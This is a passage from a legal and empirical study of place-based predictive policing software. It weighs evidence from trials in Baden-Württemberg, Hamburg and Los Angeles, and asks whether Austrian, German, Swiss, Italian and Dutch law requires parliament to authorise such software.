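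Even a system that issued patrol orders would have no authority of its own, because Austrian officials follow instructions from their superiors and a program is not a superior. A commander would have to adopt its output as his own orders, perhaps months in advance. Legally, they would remain his orders even if he never looked at them, so control over patrols can pass from the commander to the software without any change in the statute.

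Whether software extends what police could already do by hand depends on the task. Austria had about 19 residential burglaries a day in 2024. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each, checking for recent break-ins nearby, could cover the whole country in 190 minutes. The Zurich officer who said that PRECOBS only does an experienced officer's work faster therefore has a good point about near-repeat forecasting. The same argument doesn't apply to a model that scores every part of a city. Vienna covers about 415 square kilometres, or 6,640 cells of 250 by 250 metres, and scoring each cell anew for three daily shifts means almost 20,000 scores a day, which nobody produced by hand.

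Adensamer and Klausner argue that nobody can remain completely unobserved, because the models compare all areas or people without gaps. This is a serious objection to scoring people, but a much weaker one to a burglary map, on which a street without burglaries is just a zero. Patrol hours are also limited, so unless a force gains officers, every extra hour in a flagged area is taken from somewhere else. Police reach therefore grows for some residents and shrinks for others.

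The change in control is clearest in the risk terrain model. In the earlier example, a nearby park has a weight of 1.5 and old housing a weight of 2.0, and the model flags every score above 3. A street with both scores exactly 3.0 and stays off the map. If the analyst adds a weight of 1.2 for low average income, a poorer street with the same two features scores 3.6 and may keep its flag all year. An analyst or a vendor, rather than a commander, has decided that poorer streets should see more police, by including a variable that predicted burglaries slightly better.

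Still, not every shift in control calls for a statute. Egbert and Leese write that officers on foot once had to pass fixed checkpoints at set times so that their superiors could monitor them. The patrol car and the two-way radio, which became widespread in the 1960s, let officers roam much more freely. Officers therefore owe to equipment much of the discretion that forecasting software may now take away. Few people would say that the radio needed parliament's approval, so critics must explain why a forecast is different. The income example offers one reason, since a forecast can build in a judgement about which residents deserve attention in a way that a radio cannot.

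The fully automatic system is hypothetical, but commercial products have moved towards it. The American company SoundThinking has sold a program called ResourceRouter that generates patrol assignments for each shift. SoundThinking took over engineers and patents from PredPol's maker when that firm closed at the end of 2023. The police departments Egbert and Leese studied deliberately chose not to automate fully. One interviewee said that doing so would be no technical problem, but that his department wanted a human to make the final decision.

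### How much the alerts changed patrols

The best measurement of reach comes from Baden-Württemberg, where the police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe tried PRECOBS a second time from August 2017 to June 2018. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) describes an experiment built into this trial. During the darker months, each forecast that the operators had accepted was randomly assigned to an experimental or a control group. The local police received alerts only for forecasts in the experimental group. For those in the control group, officers responded to the original burglary as they normally would.

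Anonymised GPS data from police vehicles showed how long patrols spent within 500 metres of the burglary, usually over seven days. That time rose by 100 to 125 per cent with an alert and by roughly 30 to 75 per cent without one, because police patrol near burglary sites anyway. Comparing alert weeks only with ordinary weeks would therefore overstate the software's effect. In an area that normally gets 100 minutes of patrol, the alert itself adds between 25 and 95 minutes.

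The increase also depended on the police force. Stuttgart police spent an average of 79 working hours on each alert and Karlsruhe police spent 31, although both used the same software under the same statute. Much of the increase therefore came from staffing decisions, which a police chief could also have made using a pin map.

During these hours, officers did more than drive through the flagged areas. In the first trial, in the winter of 2015–16, they documented an average of 16.5 identity checks and 9.4 vehicle checks in their records on the alerts. Without a count from similar areas that had no alert, these figures don't show that the software led to more checks.

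Most of the patrol officers interviewed by Egbert and Leese said forecasts had not fundamentally changed their work. In a risk area they drove a little slower, used the side streets, or turned down the radio and opened the window to listen. Some said cars with eastern European number plates caught their attention, as they had before the forecasts. If a forecast makes such officers more attentive, they will not direct the extra attention equally at everyone.

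Other patrols may not have acted on the alerts. A senior officer complained of colleagues who put the alert in their back pocket and forgot about it. Some city-centre stations had no time for risk areas between Thursday and Saturday because their cars went from one call to the next. Officers have reasons to describe their own work as unchanged, so the GPS data are better evidence of where they went, but the interviews are more informative about what they did there.

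### Whether fewer burglaries followed

The software would also extend what the police can do if it made them much more effective, but the evidence that it does is weak. In the Baden-Württemberg experiment, 82 per cent of the automatic alerts sent to the local police had no follow-up burglary in the area, compared with 67 per cent of those held back. For alerts that operators created themselves, the figures were 73 per cent of those sent and 84 per cent of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

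Gerstner and Dohse did find a significant effect after adjusting for other factors. Alerts passed on to the local police had on average 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries, a large difference given the control group's average of 0.42. The estimated effect was larger near main roads. At 500 metres from the nearest motorway or federal road junction, the expected number of follow-up burglaries fell from 0.7 to 0.3, and at two kilometres it fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

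The 0.29 is hard to interpret because the model holds police density constant, although alerts are supposed to work mainly by increasing it. The figure therefore leaves out at least part of the effect of more patrol cars. It might reflect foot patrols and plain-clothes officers, whom vehicle GPS doesn't capture, or it might be chance.

There were also too few alerts to detect a modest effect reliably. Suppose alerts prevent a quarter of follow-up burglaries, reducing the average from 0.42 to 0.315 per alert. If burglaries occur independently, an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level needs about 7.84 × (0.42 + 0.315) / 0.105² ≈ 520 alerts in each group. Stuttgart and Karlsruhe together had 0.81 alerts a day, so they would have needed about three and a half years to produce enough for both groups.

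Even at face value, the benefit in Stuttgart required about 270 working hours per prevented burglary (79 hours per alert divided by 0.29 burglaries prevented per alert), though officers would have worked some of those hours in the area anyway. The calculation also leaves out burglars who went to the next town instead, which the experiment could not measure.

The experiment is still much better evidence than police anecdotes. A senior officer told Egbert and Leese that in autumn 2015, when many refugees were arriving and the extra patrols were needed elsewhere, every follow-up burglary PRECOBS had forecast happened. In Baden-Württemberg, however, between two thirds and five sixths of the alerts held back had no follow-up burglary. Ordinary patrols continued there, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

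Hamburg's police decided against a pilot and had researchers examine the idea first. Hauber, Jarchow and Rabitz-Suhr (2019), in *Prädiktionspotenzial schwere Einbruchskriminalität*, tested whether burglaries in the city between October 2016 and September 2017 clustered in space and time. Victims often know only that the break-in happened while they were out, so the researchers also ran 1,000 simulations with random times from these intervals. They found clusters within a single day, probably because burglars broke into several homes on one outing, but no consistent pattern from the next day on.

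This removes the basis for a seven-day flag in Hamburg. In Baden-Württemberg's first trial, half of the alerts reached the local police more than about 20 hours after the burglary, when most of a same-day cluster would be over. Hamburg's investigators also often entered the details of a burglary only when they closed the case. A near-repeat program in Hamburg would have increased police presence in streets with no demonstrable extra risk. In Austria, such patrols would be a legal problem as well as a waste if they relied on section 22(2) SPG, which requires attacks to be probable. The finding covers one city and one year, so it doesn't rule out near repeats in Vienna.

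The most favourable results come from the United States. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared a model of the kind used for earthquakes with police analysts' forecasts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the Kent police in England. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, crime in the Los Angeles trial was 7.4 per cent lower per thousand minutes of patrol when officers followed the model instead of the analysts. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports the reduction as 4.3 crimes a week at average patrol levels, which implies a baseline of about 58 crimes a week (4.3 / 0.074).

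Officers had the same legal authority under both methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing where to patrol. If the result is right, software can make an unchanged power more effective, though only modestly. Some of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, as in the later Los Angeles experiment, which is a reason for caution. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

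Many police forces have since given up the software. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early user, banned predictive policing in the same year. Gluba (2020) reported that Baden-Württemberg planned no further use after its trials, while North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria were still using forecasting software. By December 2022, researchers knew of only three German states still using it (Berlin, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia), out of seven that had at least tried it.

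### Who decides where the car goes

Even if a program does little about burglary, it may change who runs the patrols. Adensamer and Klausner fear automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a system's suggestions. With PRECOBS, the operator is at risk of this bias. The operator is a police employee who accepts or rejects each forecast and has typically been trained in a two-day course given by the vendor.

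The operators Egbert and Leese met rejected some alerts, for example when the only thing stolen was a television that a former partner had taken back after a break-up. In some departments they accepted about half of the alerts, in others up to 80 per cent. In Baden-Württemberg's first trial, operators passed on 183 of 206 alerts, or 89 per cent. A high acceptance rate does not prove bias, since the forecasts may have been plausible. A better test would be to mix in some deliberately implausible alerts and count how many the operators reject.

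Some operators admitted that they accepted doubtful alerts for a different reason: they found it safer than having to explain later why they had rejected a correct one. If a burglary follows a rejected alert, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a patrol sent on a useless alert looks like a success because the street stays quiet. Even a careful operator with no particular faith in computers would therefore send out too many alerts. Better training won't fix this, but the force could review accepted alerts as critically as rejected ones.

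Sometimes an experienced operator, rather than the vendor or the commander, controlled where patrols went, without any written rule. Critics of automation do not expect this. One operator had 20 active alerts at once, far more than the patrols could handle, and no criteria for choosing between them, so he picked some at random. Another adjusted the program's settings to get fewer alerts when there were too many and more when it was quiet.

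The vendor's choices are harder to see. PRECOBS compares each new burglary with a catalogue of "triggers", features such as the method of entry that suggest a professional who will return, and "anti-triggers" that suggest the opposite. It issues automatic alerts only in areas where past burglaries were often followed by others. An operator can follow this logic for a single alert, but she will have difficulty noticing that the configuration has excluded a street from alerts altogether. Police can also build their own software. According to Landeskriminalamt NRW's *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA* (2018), the police of North Rhine-Westphalia did so for burglaries and vehicle crime. This keeps the choices inside the public administration, although most patrol officers still cannot see them.

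Centralising a choice spreads its errors to more people. In their 2021 article, Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of one official from the "wholesale bias" of a system that everyone must use. Their example is a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. If she handles twelve cases a day on 250 days a year, she affects 3,000 people. A program with a similar bias that guides ten caseworkers at each of 30 offices affects up to 900,000, and nobody can avoid it by asking for a different official. The same applies to patrols, where one supervisor's prejudice about a district lasts only until his shift ends or he is transferred. However, a central model can be easier to correct, because an error can be removed everywhere at once after it is found.

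They also describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which everyone involved can blame the others. Management chose the system, programmers built it, others check its quality, and the officer who acts on the result can't judge whether it discriminates. They propose that an employee's responsibility should never exceed her freedom to decide. For patrol software, this means that if a supervisor can't see why a street is on the map, the commander who ordered him to use the map should answer for the street's inclusion in his place.

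The decision to buy the software often came from above the police. Egbert and Leese describe a German interior minister who wanted to use predictive policing in his election campaign and announced that the police would soon have new software. Elsewhere, a senior officer learned that his project would start the following week. In some states, opposition members of parliament demanded the technology and treated its absence as a failure of government. This partly supports Adensamer and Klausner, since a rushed purchase settled the matter before anyone had weighed the risks. It also complicates their picture of police forces that act ahead of elected politicians, because the politicians themselves were sometimes in a hurry.

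### If the software hardly works

Weak results from predictive policing complicate the arguments of both its critics and its defenders. A critic who says that forecasts do almost nothing against burglary can't easily add that they give the police formidable new abilities. A defender who replies that the software changes very little undermines the main reason for buying it. Adensamer and Klausner face the critic's problem in a 2021 article that calls crime prediction ultimately futile but also warns of its dangers.

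Critics can answer that police power over residents depends on what officers do, because residents experience the patrols and any identity checks whether or not burglaries fall. In Baden-Württemberg, patrol time in alert areas at least doubled, while the effect on burglaries remained uncertain. To refute the claim that the software widens police power, defenders would have to show that officers ignored the alerts, and the GPS data show that on the whole they did not. Where patrols come with identity checks, weak effects on crime strengthen the objection, since a burden on residents is hard to justify without a benefit.

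Some defenders point to benefits other than crime reduction. The Berlin think tank interface accepts that an effect on crime is hard to prove but sees enough other potential to continue with care. The detectives whom Gerstner and Dohse interviewed valued PRECOBS for its quick overview of recent burglaries. Operators also believed that patrol officers accepted instructions more readily when they came with an alert. The overview is useful, but a good digital map provides it without directing patrols. If officers comply more readily because a computer is involved, that is a reason to check the forecasts more carefully, especially when they are no better than the supervisor's own judgement.

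A more convincing defence is that a small benefit is enough to justify a small burden. This seems right for a seven-day flag that only leads to a few extra passes by a police car, provided that near repeats occur in the city. The defence does not extend to risk terrain modelling with income data, because those flags can last all year and trials of short-lived burglary forecasts provide little evidence that this modelling has any benefit.

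In 2019, Adensamer and Klausner thought that evaluation might be impossible in principle, because a forecast burglary that doesn't happen can mean either a successful patrol or a bad forecast. They wrote that if nobody found a method, one would have to question the whole concept. The experiment in Baden-Württemberg showed that holding back a random half of the alerts largely solves that problem. The remaining problem is the shortage of burglaries. Austria has a much larger number of cases, so it could run such a trial nationally before adopting a new program, and count identity checks as well as break-ins.

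On the present evidence, step 2 of Adensamer and Klausner's argument is too strong for near-repeat alerts in Austria. The alerts leave police authority unchanged, add a limited amount of patrol time and shift some control to an operator who can still refuse. The step is much more plausible for a model that permanently marks poorer streets, and for a system whose orders nobody reviews. "Extending powers" describes both cases poorly because the important change is in control. The police are allowed to do no more than before, but someone outside the chain of command has decided whom they watch.

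## Which decisions the legislature must take itself

Adding a weight for low income to a model determines which residents see more of the police, and Adensamer and Klausner want the legislature to make such choices. They need a reason that does not depend on rights, because an ordinary patrol restricts nobody's rights.

"Parliament must decide" can be a legal claim or a policy claim. The legal claim, which a court can enforce, is that the police act unlawfully if they use patrol-steering software without a statute that expressly authorises it. The policy claim is that parliament ought to decide even if the law allows the interior ministry to go ahead alone, and it takes effect only if a majority in parliament supports it.

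### Article 18 of the Austrian constitution

Article 18(1) of Austria's Federal Constitutional Act (Bundes-Verfassungsgesetz) allows the entire public administration to act only on the basis of statutes. This rule covers patrols as well as arrests, so critics who rely on it are right that police in Austria need a statutory basis for using patrol-steering software, and they don't have to show that it affects anyone's rights. But statutes already cover police patrols, prevention and crime data, so the question is how precise these statutes have to be.

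The Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) derives a requirement of definiteness from Article 18. A statute must guide the authorities closely enough for a court to check whether they followed it. The precision required depends on the subject. If a statute lets officials interfere with people's rights, the Court demands precise conditions. In land-use planning, the legislature may largely confine itself to goals and a procedure, because it cannot specify in advance what should stand on every plot.

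Patrol planning is more like land-use planning than an arrest. Section 5(4) SPG requires patrols, section 22(2) gives them the purpose of preventing probable attacks, and section 58a lists the permitted data and mentions crime analysis. A court reviewing a near-repeat program could therefore check whether it used data not on the list, or whether burglaries in the city cluster at all. These provisions give a fair amount of guidance for an activity that barely affects anyone's rights, and they should satisfy Article 18.

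The court would have much less guidance for reviewing a risk terrain model. The SPG does not settle whether average income may count, how heavily, or how high a score must be before the police flag a street. In the earlier example, a street was on the map only because of the weight given to low income. Apart from the ban on discrimination, the statute gives no reason to include that street rather than leave it off.

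Critics could argue that this is too vague for Article 18, but the same argument would make much ordinary patrol planning unconstitutional, because the SPG also has no rule on supervisors who believe that poorer streets need more patrols. The Constitutional Court would probably not go that far. It might still treat a fixed rule for a whole city differently from one supervisor's judgement on one evening, because parliament could easily have written the fixed rule down. This distinction is the critics' best argument under Article 18, but it works only against particular factors in a model and does not apply to the burglary map.

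### The German essential-matters doctrine

Germany's Basic Law has no equally sweeping provision. The courts have instead developed the essential-matters doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie), which requires parliament to decide the most important questions itself, above all those concerning basic rights, rather than leave them to the administration. The doctrine governs both whether a statute is needed and how much it must settle.

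Most of the cases turn on basic rights. A few rulings indicate what else can make a matter essential:

- In 1984 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the federal government could agree to the stationing of American Pershing II missiles without a statute. Few decisions have mattered more to the German public, but the Court pointed out that the government has democratic legitimacy of its own.
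- In 1998 the same Court allowed schools to adopt a bitterly disputed spelling reform without a specific statute. Political controversy alone did not make the question essential.
- In 1999 the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia stopped the state's premier from merging the ministries of justice and the interior by decree. Because of what the merger meant for the separation of powers and the courts, it needed a statute, although no citizen's rights were directly at stake.

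The 1999 ruling gives critics some support, because it shows that even a decision about the government's own organisation can be reserved for parliament. But the merger affected the basic structure of the state, which a burglary map does not, and disagreement about the map is not enough to make it a matter for parliament.

The doctrine is more restrictive when software assesses people. Schiemann (2022), reviewing Sommerer's book on person-based forecasting, reports Sommerer's finding that German law contains no legal basis for it except for airline passenger data. States that wanted to use such systems would have to pass new statutes. Place-based forecasting lacks the usual reason for applying the doctrine, so its critics need another reason to call it essential.

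Lind (2023), in *Das raumbezogene Predictive Policing in Deutschland*, a dissertation from Saarland University, first examines the rights that place-based software might affect, including informational self-determination, property, the home and equal treatment. She then asks separately whether the essential-matters doctrine requires a statute, and considers the state's monopoly on force, the available controls and legal remedies, and the specific dangers of automated data analysis.

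One argument for requiring a statute rests on the state's monopoly on force. Residents may not set up a rival police force or break down a burglar's door themselves, so they depend on how the state distributes its protection and have to be able to trust the authorities that distribute it. This is a good reason for having police statutes, but it applies equally to duty rosters and the number of police stations, so it doesn't explain why forecasting software needs a statute of its own.

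The case for requiring the legislature to decide gains some force when a private company supplies the method. Lind treats PRECOBS as a special case and discusses the Federal Constitutional Court's 2009 ruling on voting computers, which held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Only a more modest requirement carries over to policing, that some public body must be able to examine the vendor's method. Applying the ruling strictly would rule out any forecasting program that officers and residents can't follow, but elections have to be public, whereas the police have good reason to keep next week's patrol plan from burglars.

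*Control and legal protection.* If no right is affected, no resident can go to court, so nobody outside the police tests the forecast. The Humanistische Union article adds that a forecast can make police knowledge look more objective without making it more accessible to parliaments or judges. The article also recalls that Hamburg's Higher Administrative Court objected to "danger areas" in 2015 partly because the police themselves determined when the conditions for their powers were met.

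The lack of judicial control is the most convincing of these grounds. Parliament can normally leave details open because courts will correct the worst mistakes, but here they mostly can't. Yet an officer's hunch is no easier to review. The same article concedes that a forecast without personal data can be gentler on rights than officers' subjective judgement or a video camera, since the program treats all entries alike. Software can also log why it flagged a street, while a hunch leaves no such record. The lack of judicial control is therefore a reason to demand records and outside checks, and only indirectly a reason to demand a statute.

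Automated analysis of burglary counts reveals far less about people than hessenDATA did, but some German patrol-steering software also uses other data. According to Sprenger and Brodowski's *AI and administration of criminal justice* (2023), SKALA in North Rhine-Westphalia also draws on population structure, rents and incomes, and Berlin's KrimPro can use public demographic data.

For these programs, the grounds for requiring a decision by parliament reinforce each other. The judgement built into an income factor can apply across a whole state for years, and hardly anyone can challenge it in court. The choice to use such factors can therefore reasonably be called essential, which would mean that parliament has to decide whether the police may use them, though it would not have to approve every program. The case is too weak for near-repeat forecasting alone. The firmer requirements concern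 the underlying data and what officers do in flagged areas, both of which Lind examines at length.

### The Swiss legality principle

Article 5 of the Swiss Federal Constitution makes law the basis and limit of all state action. Article 36 requires a legal basis for any restriction of fundamental rights, and serious restrictions must be in a statute. Schweizer and Müller (2008) explain in *Zwecke, Möglichkeiten und Grenzen der Gesetzgebung im Polizeibereich* that this legality principle makes official action predictable and equal, and protects the democratic division of responsibilities. The legislature must regulate important matters in the statute itself and may not leave them to a government ordinance.

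As in Austria, critics don't strictly need to show an interference. But Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court demands less precision in police law than critics would like, reasoning that dangers take too many forms to describe in advance. It accepted a rule from the canton of Graubünden that let the police order "the necessary measures" in connection with an event, although the rule set no specific thresholds and didn't say which places or people it covered. A general duty to patrol must then be definite enough for sending a car down a street, since the Graubünden rule was definite enough for ordering people to leave.

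Under the looser standard, Schweizer and Müller write, other safeguards have to make up for a vague rule. Officials must respect proportionality and equal treatment, people need working legal remedies, and the government, parliament, media and public must exercise political control. Patrol plans fall short on the last two. Residents have practically no remedy, and the public can't control a program it doesn't know about. A Swiss critic could therefore argue, without challenging the general patrol duty, that a police force relying on it must at least disclose which software it uses and how. Disclosure is a more modest demand than a new statute and follows more directly from the law.

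Schweizer and Müller want stricter standards. They point out that even when a danger is unforeseeable, the police response is usually predictable, because officers have practised it and follow internal instructions. The legislature could therefore describe that response too. They also argue that new technology needs an express, democratically approved legal basis, even if nobody could foresee it, because it can bring serious new interferences with rights. Zurich's government defended an open-ended rule on surveillance devices by saying it would allow for technical progress, but Schweizer and Müller doubt that the rule would cover biometric recognition.

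That reasoning depends on interference, so it does not apply to a burglary map. A historical example they give is more troubling for the permissive side. For decades, the only statutory basis for Switzerland's political policing was a provision that gave the federal prosecutor the staff needed for an information service. The government regulated the rest through decrees and ordinances, some secret, without clear criteria for whom to watch. A parliamentary inquiry reported on this in 1989. Keeping files on people is far more serious than planning patrols, and a burglary map is unlikely to end in the same way. But the example shows the risk of treating a provision about staff and organisation as permission for whatever the staff later do.

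### A democratic argument that does not depend on rights

These constitutional rules all become stricter as the burden on individuals grows. "Democratic Policing", a 2015 article by the American law professors Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko, instead compares the police with other American agencies. Those agencies usually need authority from a legislature, and they often have to publish draft rules and invite comments before they act. The police use force and watch people, yet they mostly work under very broad statutes and internal rules that the public had no part in writing. Courts control them afterwards, by excluding evidence or awarding damages.

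Friedman and Ponomarenko want rules that exist before the police act, are open to the public, and come from a legislature or from a procedure in which the public can take part. Applied to patrol-steering software, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The police make policy choices that affect the public.
2. Courts examine whether a choice violates someone's rights, and not whether the public would have wanted it.
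3. A choice can therefore be perfectly lawful and still have no public approval.
4. So the public or its representatives should have a say before the police put the choice into practice.

The second step fits patrol plans particularly well. Seiler, a former judge of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, criticises the courts in *Risiko & Recht* (2023) for overlooking the difference between individual and collective risk. He is writing about risks in general, but the distinction helps here. Suppose a district has 20,000 homes, and burglars break into 1 per cent of them each year. The police move some of the district's patrols to a flagged area elsewhere, and the risk rises to 1.05 per cent. That adds one in 2,000 to each household's annual risk, an increase that nobody would notice or be able to sue over. Across the district, it means 10 more burglaries a year (20,000 × 0.0005).

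Somebody has to decide whether to accept those ten burglaries in exchange for fewer burglaries elsewhere. This is an ordinary political question about how to distribute a public service, and individual rights don't determine the answer. Sommerer makes a related point by opening her 2017 article with a line from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who asked whether society will let programmers choose its values.

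The argument's first step has a weakness, because almost everything a police force does affects the public. If parliament had to approve every choice that moves ten burglaries from one district to another, it would have to approve holiday rosters too. The argument therefore needs a threshold, which could sensibly depend on how long a choice lasts, how many people it covers and whether it treats residents differently because of who they are. A seven-day flag after a burglary falls below that threshold, while a permanent weight for low income is well above it.

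A vote also doesn't guarantee a fair result. Most voters live outside the poorest districts, and a majority might be happy for the police to concentrate there. Democratic approval would make the choice legitimate in one respect, but people in those districts would still need the ban on discrimination to protect them from the majority.

Parliament does not always have to make this decision itself. Silverman reports in *AI and the Administration of Justice in the United States of America* that no federal or state statute defines predictive policing, but local ordinances in Santa Cruz, Pittsburgh, New Orleans and Oakland do. Cities can legislate because they run their own police forces. In Germany, as Sommerer notes, the decision lies with the federal states, so a state parliament would be the natural body to make it. Austria's police are a federal body under the interior minister, so the decision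 would have to come from the national parliament or from a published ministerial ordinance that the public could comment on first.

The argument is also somewhat weaker in Austria because of how its police are structured. Friedman and Ponomarenko are concerned with police chiefs who often have wide freedom and few rules, whereas an Austrian police commander takes instructions from a minister who answers to parliament. Whether this is enough for democratic control is one of the main points of disagreement.

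### What the Italian courts did without a new statute

Italian administrative courts faced a similar problem after the education ministry used software to assign teachers to schools. Teachers ended up far from home and could not find out why. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, set out conditions for such software in 2019, without waiting for parliament to regulate it. Rossa (2025), in *Legal Considerations on Predictive Policing Based on Italian 'Algorithmic Administration' Principles*, summarises them:

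- *Transparency*: the authority must give the person affected access to the source code and, if the program learns from data, to those data, so that the person can really understand how it works.
- *Non-discrimination*: the program must not discriminate against individuals or groups, whether on purpose or by accident.
- *Non-exclusivity*: a program may not take the decision alone, and an official must monitor it and accept responsibility for it.

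The reasoning behind the first principle is that people can only challenge what they can understand, and without a challenge courts have nothing to review. Parliament later adopted the principles for public contracts in the procurement code of 2023, and its AI law of September 2025 allows authorities to use AI only to support an official who remains solely responsible for the resulting act.

Italian police have also used forecasting software, including X-Law in Naples and KeyCrime in Milan. But the principles are hard to apply to patrol plans, because they developed around decisions addressed to specific people. A teacher who receives a posting can ask for the code that produced it. A resident of a flagged street receives no decision, so she would first have to establish that the patrol plan legally concerns her, as she would in Austria and Germany.

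The principles are more useful as a list of what good rules should contain. PRECOBS lets an operator reject an alert, which at least formally satisfies non-exclusivity. Its undisclosed algorithm would fail the transparency test if anyone were entitled to apply that test. A near-repeat program that the police wrote themselves could meet both requirements fairly easily.

The Italian experience also weakens the critics' legal claim. Courts there developed demanding rules for algorithms from general administrative law, so a missing statute does not have to mean a legal vacuum. But judges can't decide whether the police should use the software at all. Rossa frames that decision as a trade-off between security and rights, and assumes that such tools can prevent crimes with a very high probability. The field trials give little support for that assumption, and a smaller security benefit changes the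 trade-off.

### The executive's replies

The permissive side has answers to all of this, and some are better against the legal claim than against the policy claim.

*Patrol planning is internal organisation.* Under Article 20 of the Austrian constitution, officials follow their superiors' instructions, and a superior can issue general instructions without a special statute. Commanders have always decided where cars go. Stuttgart's police spent more hours on each alert than Karlsruhe's, and nobody suggests they needed a vote in the state parliament to do so. A legislature would set patrol routes badly, because it meets too rarely and knows too little about recent break-ins.

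For near-repeat forecasting, this reply defeats the legal claim, because the software informs an instruction that the commander could have given anyway. The reply is also strong against the policy claim, since parliament has little to settle beyond the permission in section 58a.

The reply becomes weaker as the criteria move away from crime. Telling officers to patrol more where people earn less involves a social judgement, while sending them where burglaries have happened is a matter of running a police force, even if the two instructions look the same on a duty sheet. The North Rhine-Westphalian merger case also shows that calling a matter internal doesn't settle who may decide it. The executive is not a neutral judge of what counts as internal either. Sprenger and Brodowski report that Bavaria's interior ministry bought Palantir's analysis software in 2022 and was still considering afterwards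 whether the software needed a specific legal basis.

Police marked crimes on maps with pins for generations without a statute authorising the practice. If a forecast is only a better map, it arguably needs no statute either. Forecasting does have historical roots in crime mapping, although Egbert and Krasmann also see a break in how the software reorganises police work.

The reply that supervisors have long planned patrols with pins on a map, without a specific statute, is only half true in Austria, where section 58a covers crime analysis for patrols. That statute probably supports defenders of the software better than the earlier practice does. Elsewhere the reply has some legal force, because it would be odd if a supervisor's map became unlawful once a program drew it. But a long practice without a statute shows only that nobody has challenged it successfully, as the Swiss political police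 illustrate. The reply also fails against the policy claim, because parliament may have good reason to discuss a model that scores every street in the country even if it had none to discuss a map that one supervisor used in one station.

*Laws that name a technology quickly become outdated.* Sprenger and Brodowski record that the German state of Bavaria began regular use of PRECOBS in 2015 or 2016 and ended it in 2021 for lack of data. Lower Saxony introduced its own program, PreMAP, in 2017 and had dropped it by 2022. A statute naming either product would have been out of date within a few years.

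The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in its 1978 case on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act required precautions that matched the state of science and technology, without specifying them. The Court accepted the open wording because it kept the protection up to date. But it also held that parliament itself had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear power.

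A police statute could follow the same pattern by fixing the purpose, the kinds of data, the prohibited factors and the duty to test the results, while leaving the choice of program to the police. These rules would not become outdated faster than the rest of the SPG. The reply is therefore good drafting advice, but it does not refute either claim. The legal claim fails for near-repeat forecasting because existing law is definite enough, not because better law would be impossible to write.

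Open wording can leave the important choices to the authorities even when parliament has passed a law. Sprenger and Brodowski mention this criticism of Germany's passenger data act, which lets officials design the patterns that mark a traveller as suspicious. They also describe RADAR-iTE, a questionnaire that the German police use to score the risk that a known Islamist will commit an attack. The statute behind it refers only to the "further processing of personal data". An equally general law on patrol-steering software would add little to section 58a.

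*Parliament already has control.* It approves the budget, questions ministers and can dismiss them. Austrian members of parliament have asked ministers about forecasting software, and the little the public knows about it comes partly from the answers. This is a strong legal argument, because a minister who answers to parliament gives democratic legitimacy to the decisions made under him. In the German missile ruling, the court accepted this for a far weightier decision than the use of forecasting software.

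How well parliamentary control answers the policy claim depends on how well that control works. Legislators learn little from the budget, because police staff can write a program themselves without a conspicuous purchase. The Humanistische Union article reports that Austria's Federal Criminal Police Office has used such an in-house near-repeat program since 2015. The largest cost is officers' time, which is in the budget wherever they patrol. Parliamentary questions work better, but only if they are worded correctly, since a question about "artificial intelligence" may miss a simple forecasting program.

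Dismissing a minister is too drastic a remedy for a badly chosen variable in the software, and the majority that would have to do it normally supports him. A bill gives the opposition more opportunities to scrutinise and contest the choice. The ministry usually sends the bill out for comment, a committee can debate it, and a third of the members of the Nationalrat can later challenge the statute before the Constitutional Court. They have no comparable way to challenge an internal instruction.

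The statute that critics demand could give the police more power than they have now. Lind lists among the dangers of predictive policing that legislatures will keep creating new powers that apply ever earlier, before any concrete danger exists. A ministry that has to go to parliament for a burglary map may well ask for easier identity checks in flagged areas at the same time.

For near-repeat forecasting, a simpler solution would be for the ministry to publish which programs the police use, what data and factors go into them, and what tests have found. This would make parliamentary questions and press scrutiny much more effective, and the minister could order it without any new law. The policy claim is right, however, about income, origin and similar characteristics of residents. Parliament should vote on whether the police may use these to plan patrols before they start doing so.

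## Powers derived from police duties in the Netherlands, England, Canada and the United States

For ten years, police across the Netherlands sent patrols to squares on a forecast map, which Austrian critics fear their own police might also do. The Dutch police cited the general description of their duties as the legal basis. No court is known to have ruled on whether that was sufficient.

Courts in the Netherlands, England and Canada have ruled on what a general police duty authorises, in cases about phone tracking, facial recognition and arrests. In these countries a duty can justify some interference with rights, whereas in Austria and Germany a police task never includes a power to interfere with them. American courts mostly leave patrols to police chiefs and don't consider what the duty authorises.

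In the earlier burglary example, a forecast sends a patrol car through a few flagged streets at dusk, and the officers stop nobody. No court in the four countries is known to have ruled on this exact situation, so any answer is an inference from rulings on other questions.

### The Dutch police task and slight intrusions

Article 3 of the Dutch Police Act 2012 (Staatsblad, 2012) gives the police the task of upholding the legal order and helping those who need it. They must do so in accordance with the law and under the authority in charge, which is the mayor for public order and the prosecutor for criminal investigations. The article does not mention patrols or data.

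Dutch courts have nevertheless read a limited permission into it. Borgers (2015), in *De normering van 'lichte' opsporingshandelingen*, explains the Supreme Court's settled rule. Officers may use an investigative method that no statute regulates if it meets two conditions:

- It intrudes on people's fundamental rights only to a limited extent.
- It poses no great risk to the integrity of the investigation or to the ability to check it afterwards.

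If a method fails either condition, the police need a specific power. A Dutch officer can do things under Article 3 that an Austrian officer can't do under section 28a(2) SPG, which permits only means that don't interfere with anyone's rights.

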